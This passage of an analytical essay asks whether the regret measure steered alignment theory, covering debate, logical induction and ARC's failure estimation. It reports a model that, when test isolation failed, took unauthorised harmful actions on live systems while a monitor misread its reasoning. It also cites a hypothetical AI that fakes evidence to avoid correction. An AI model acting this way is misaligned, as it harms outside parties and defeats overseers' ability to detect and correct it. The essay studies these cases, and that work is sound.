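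The low-stakes argument requires a small $\rho$, which the debate sketch gets mainly by keeping the agent offline. These tests were also meant to be offline, but the isolation failed, and the damage a run could do then depended on what the model could reach. Factors outside the test's design limited the actual harm. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

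The delay $k$ was also far too long. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody stopped the attacks while they were happening. Anthropic found one incident from January 2026 only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Retraining can't correct an error that nobody has noticed, so the delay in that case was about seven months.

The feedback was also unreliable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first reported three of the incidents. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often called the internet a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased. When Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence separately, it recognised 79% as coming from real systems, but during the incident it had clearly done so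 for only about 1% of its actions. One type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A training process that relied on either the company's initial judgement or the monitor's would have given the wrong feedback.

Some of the evidence is more favourable to the low-stakes argument. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that better training environments caused at least part of the improvement, which would fit Christiano's expectation that continued training corrects bad behaviour. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the comparison may not hold for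 real systems. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, which would shorten the delay.

The tests used models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks, so the incidents do not show a system behaving well while it waits for a decisive opportunity. Not every such incident starts with a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

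## Did the choice of regret decide what alignment theorists studied?

Theorists have proved regret bounds for learning people's preferences and for asking a mentor for help. They have proved much less about AI systems that hide their goals. One possible explanation is that regret itself steered them:

1. Theorists choose problems on which their standard measure yields theorems.
2. Regret needs a comparator, losses that the learner can observe or infer, and many rounds.
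3. Learning preferences and deciding when to ask for help meet these requirements, so they attracted theorems.
4. Hidden goals, deception, self-modification and changing values don't meet them, so they attracted fewer.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that regret influenced what learning theorists assumed when they turned to alignment. Much of alignment theory has other origins, and the neglected questions are hard whichever performance measure is used.

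### A question that regret couldn't handle

Regret requires less than it seems to. Plaut and colleagues designed a learner to avoid catastrophe without ever observing its payoffs, and Kosoy has a regret bound for rewards that an agent can't perceive directly. A theorist can even define regret for deception by using an honest system as the comparator, much as Christiano's low-stakes argument uses an aligned one.

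Delayed feedback causes more trouble. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, wanted a learner to watch shorter computations and then predict the results of ones too long to run. Their learner waits longer and longer to find out whether it was right.

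Their example uses a series of fair coins. The forecaster makes one prediction about the first coin, 10 about the second, 100 about the third and so on, and learns how each coin landed only after making all its predictions about that coin. The best prediction is always a 50% chance of heads, which has a squared error of 0.25. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has an error of 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

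After five coins, 10,000 of the 11,111 predictions concern the fifth coin. If it lands heads, the gambler's total loss is at most 1,111, while the forecaster who always said 50% has lost about 2,778. The forecaster's regret is therefore at least 15% of the number of rounds, even though each of its predictions was the best possible. If a second gambler always predicts tails, one of the two is right about each new coin, so no forecaster's average regret can go to zero.

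Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor responded by changing the measure. They compare two forecasters only on a sequence of predictions, each made after feedback on the previous one. A gambler then gets one bet per coin, so a lucky guess about the fifth coin counts once instead of 10,000 times. If the standard measure decided what theorists studied, these three would have dropped the question. This is only one case, but it is unusually clear because they tried regret first and explained why it fails.

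### Evidence of influence

The best evidence for regret's influence concerns irreversible errors. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues write that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. They knew of only two earlier papers that used outside help to prove regret guarantees on reward in MDPs with traps and no resets. Both appeared in 2019, 34 years after Lai and Robbins published their bound for bandits.

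The mechanism is also clear here, because the two-button problem gives theorists who want a regret bound a strong reason to exclude traps. But the statement is about learning theory in general. Plaut and colleagues took up irreversible errors because other learning theorists had neglected them. They kept regret as their measure but changed its definition and added a mentor.

People interested in alignment also encountered regret more directly. In 2014 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt posted *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk and where Bayesian methods were popular. Steinhardt most wanted readers to understand the part about online learning. If you bet on horses after seeing how other people have bet, you can do almost as well as the best of them, even if there are a billion of them and the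 results follow no fixed distribution. With losses between 0 and 1 per race, Hedge's bound limits the regret to about 322 over 10,000 races, or 0.03 per race.

A commenter objected that such a bound is empty without some assumption about which strategies might work. Someone who assumes nothing has to compete with every possible sequence of bets, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. With two possible bets per race there are $2^T$ sequences, and Hedge's bound on average regret becomes

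$$\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{T \ln 2^T}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}} \approx 0.59$$

Tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time. The commenter concluded that choosing the comparators is much like choosing a Bayesian prior. Steinhardt agreed that some structure is necessary, but said the bound is still valuable because it holds for adversarial data and doesn't require any of the models to be exactly right.

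Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, raised a different objection in the comments. He imagined an AI that maximises smiles. It makes people happy while it is weak, realises that its programmers would correct it if they understood its goal, and fakes the evidence until it is powerful enough to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. He asked whether online learning could deal with that. Steinhardt sketched an answer in which the AI has an extra action, "query programmer", with a small penalty such as 0.001. The AI would ask when uncertain and eventually learn to act alone.

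The idea that an AI should ask for help didn't depend on regret, although this exchange looks like a case of regret shaping what theorists studied. Yudkowsky asked about deception, and the answer in terms of regret was about when to ask for help, which later became the subject of the theorems about mentors. But Yudkowsky's own rough proposal, from a Bayesian viewpoint, was also an AI that asks its programmers when it is unsure what they want.

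One commenter on the essay was studying online learning to evaluate Paul Christiano's proposals for controlling AI, and in 2022 somebody linked to the essay in a discussion of an interview with Kosoy. This shows that people in the field knew about regret, but not that it changed what they worked on.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

Steinhardt's essay also dismissed Dutch-book arguments, which hold that an agent with incoherent beliefs will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Steinhardt preferred beliefs that match reality to beliefs that are merely consistent. Two years later, MIRI researchers built a theory on a weaker version of the Dutch-book argument.

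In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. They treat the probability of a claim as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. Roughly, their criterion is that no trader with an efficient strategy, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the number of days, can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner prices shares at 20 cents for each claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. About a tenth of these claims are true, so a trader who sells one share of each gains 10 cents per share on average, or $1,000 after 10,000 sales. To stop such profits from growing forever, the prices have to approach 10 cents.

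Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this criterion and prove that it learns to trust its own future beliefs more than its current ones. This result is relevant to self-modification, one of the topics supposedly neglected because regret doesn't fit it. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and it doesn't make decisions. The theory is closer to online learning than its origins suggest. A trader with unlimited profits plays much the same role as a comparator against which regret keeps growing, and Appel and Kosoy later used imaginary bettors to prove a regret bound.

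### How much a judge has to check

Debate came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) replaced the human judge with an efficient algorithm and showed that it could settle any problem in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

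For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below $2^{30}$ and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, so Bob picks a wrong half and Alice gives counts for its two halves. After 30 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because human judges are not algorithms and real debaters are not perfect.

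Later work measures how much the judge has to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a circuit with about a million logic gates, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with debaters whose computing power is limited. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true because 66 of 99 published papers support it, and both sides agree that the majority decides. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 don't. By checking one of the 66 at random, Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing a falsehood. If Alice had named only 50 papers, a single bad one could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check them all. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues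 prove that under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

None of these theorems uses regret. Researchers introduced it for training, where the same players face each other many times. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose regret depends only logarithmically on the number of things a player could say. The safety case based on debate also uses a regret bound for errors during deployment.

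### Predicting failures from the network itself

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, the same year he made his low-stakes argument. That argument uses regret, but ARC's research on rare catastrophic failures doesn't. ARC's researchers want to estimate how often a neural network will fail by analysing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, instead of testing it on random inputs. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

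ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's overview, explains the method with an example from number theory. The task is to estimate the average, up to $2^{30}$, of a function that is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. If the values for 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 40, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of $40/1{,}000 = 0.04$. ARC's method assumes an average of zero for the numbers it hasn't checked, so its estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. That assumption could be wrong, but the method does not assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. This matters for deception because training may have shaped a network to look good in just the cases that people check.

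So far the results are for simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this kind of analysis can beat sampling on wide networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and according to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to describe and use such structure.

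ARC's history offers some support for the idea that theorists move towards problems where they can prove things. *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that ARC shifted towards trying to outperform random sampling, partly because this goal was more concrete than its earlier ones. But the measure that attracted the researchers was an estimator's accuracy for a given amount of computing, rather than regret.

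Researchers have used other measures even for questions that suit regret. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how an AI can come to agree with people about their preferences, and counts the messages they must exchange. Nayebi proves that with very many tasks or agents, they cannot always reach agreement efficiently, even with unlimited computing power.

### What the UK AI Security Institute is asking for

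*Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda for the field, has about 60 numbered questions, seven of which mention regret. Most of the others are about how training shapes a network, how the network behaves in unfamiliar situations, and how to detect hidden goals. One is about finding a measurable sign that a model is concealing a goal different from the one it was trained on. Another is whether researchers could reconstruct such a goal from the training data and saved versions of the model. The institute is therefore asking learning theorists to study topics that regret is supposed to have crowded out.

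The questions about regret concern gaps in existing bounds. One is that online training gives only an average-case bound, so single errors could still occur. Another is how to design an algorithm with sublinear regret in an environment that contains traps and may lie outside the learner's hypotheses, with password games as a suggested test. Existing theorems treat traps and incomplete hypotheses separately, the first in Kosoy's theorem about mentors and the second in Appel and Kosoy's work.

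The agenda lists five of the seven questions as new, meaning that the institute knows of no prior work on them. It also lists questions about hidden goals as new. Evidently, a question can be stated in terms of regret and still have no theorem.

### Do the numbers help?

No available survey counts alignment theorems by the performance measure they use, so the closest figures are for research topics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, its most theoretical category, fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Over the same period, the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 figure for agent foundations may rest on very few papers, since 6 out of 34 would give 17.6%. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers, and the category doesn't separate theory that uses regret from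 theory that doesn't.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 research agendas on the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. We would expect this pattern if regret had steered the field, but the counts aren't limited to theory. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) infers from the words in titles and abstracts that many safety papers concern safe reinforcement learning, which researchers can study with or without regret. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that it has no figures on research trends. The case for regret's influence therefore rests on examples, and a different selection could make it look stronger or weaker.

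### Training, funding and difficulty

Researchers' training explains the variety of measures better than the choice of regret does. Complexity theorists who work on debate count a judge's queries. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) was written by a visitor whom a physics postdoc had invited, and ARC's estimates for random networks use cumulants, which are standard tools in statistical physics. But training is hard to separate from the choice of measure, because people trained in online learning are taught to use regret.

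Funding mainly explains why there is so little theory of any kind. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff, funded by most of the industry, work on adjusting models by optimising their outputs. That funding doesn't explain why the few remaining theorists would prefer one question to another.

The difficulty of the questions explains more of what alignment theorists studied than the choice of regret does. If a system behaves exactly like an honest one until a single act of sabotage, no test of its earlier behaviour can tell the two apart, whatever the theorist measures. As in the two-button problem, the obstacle is missing information. A theorist has to assume something about how training produces such systems, or look inside them as ARC does.

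Studying a model's internals hasn't made the questions easy either. ARC wants to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, which could expose deception. According to ARC's overview, nobody has yet stated this goal as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The overview also describes the question of what an AI should be aligned to as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, even though nothing in that agenda requires a regret bound.
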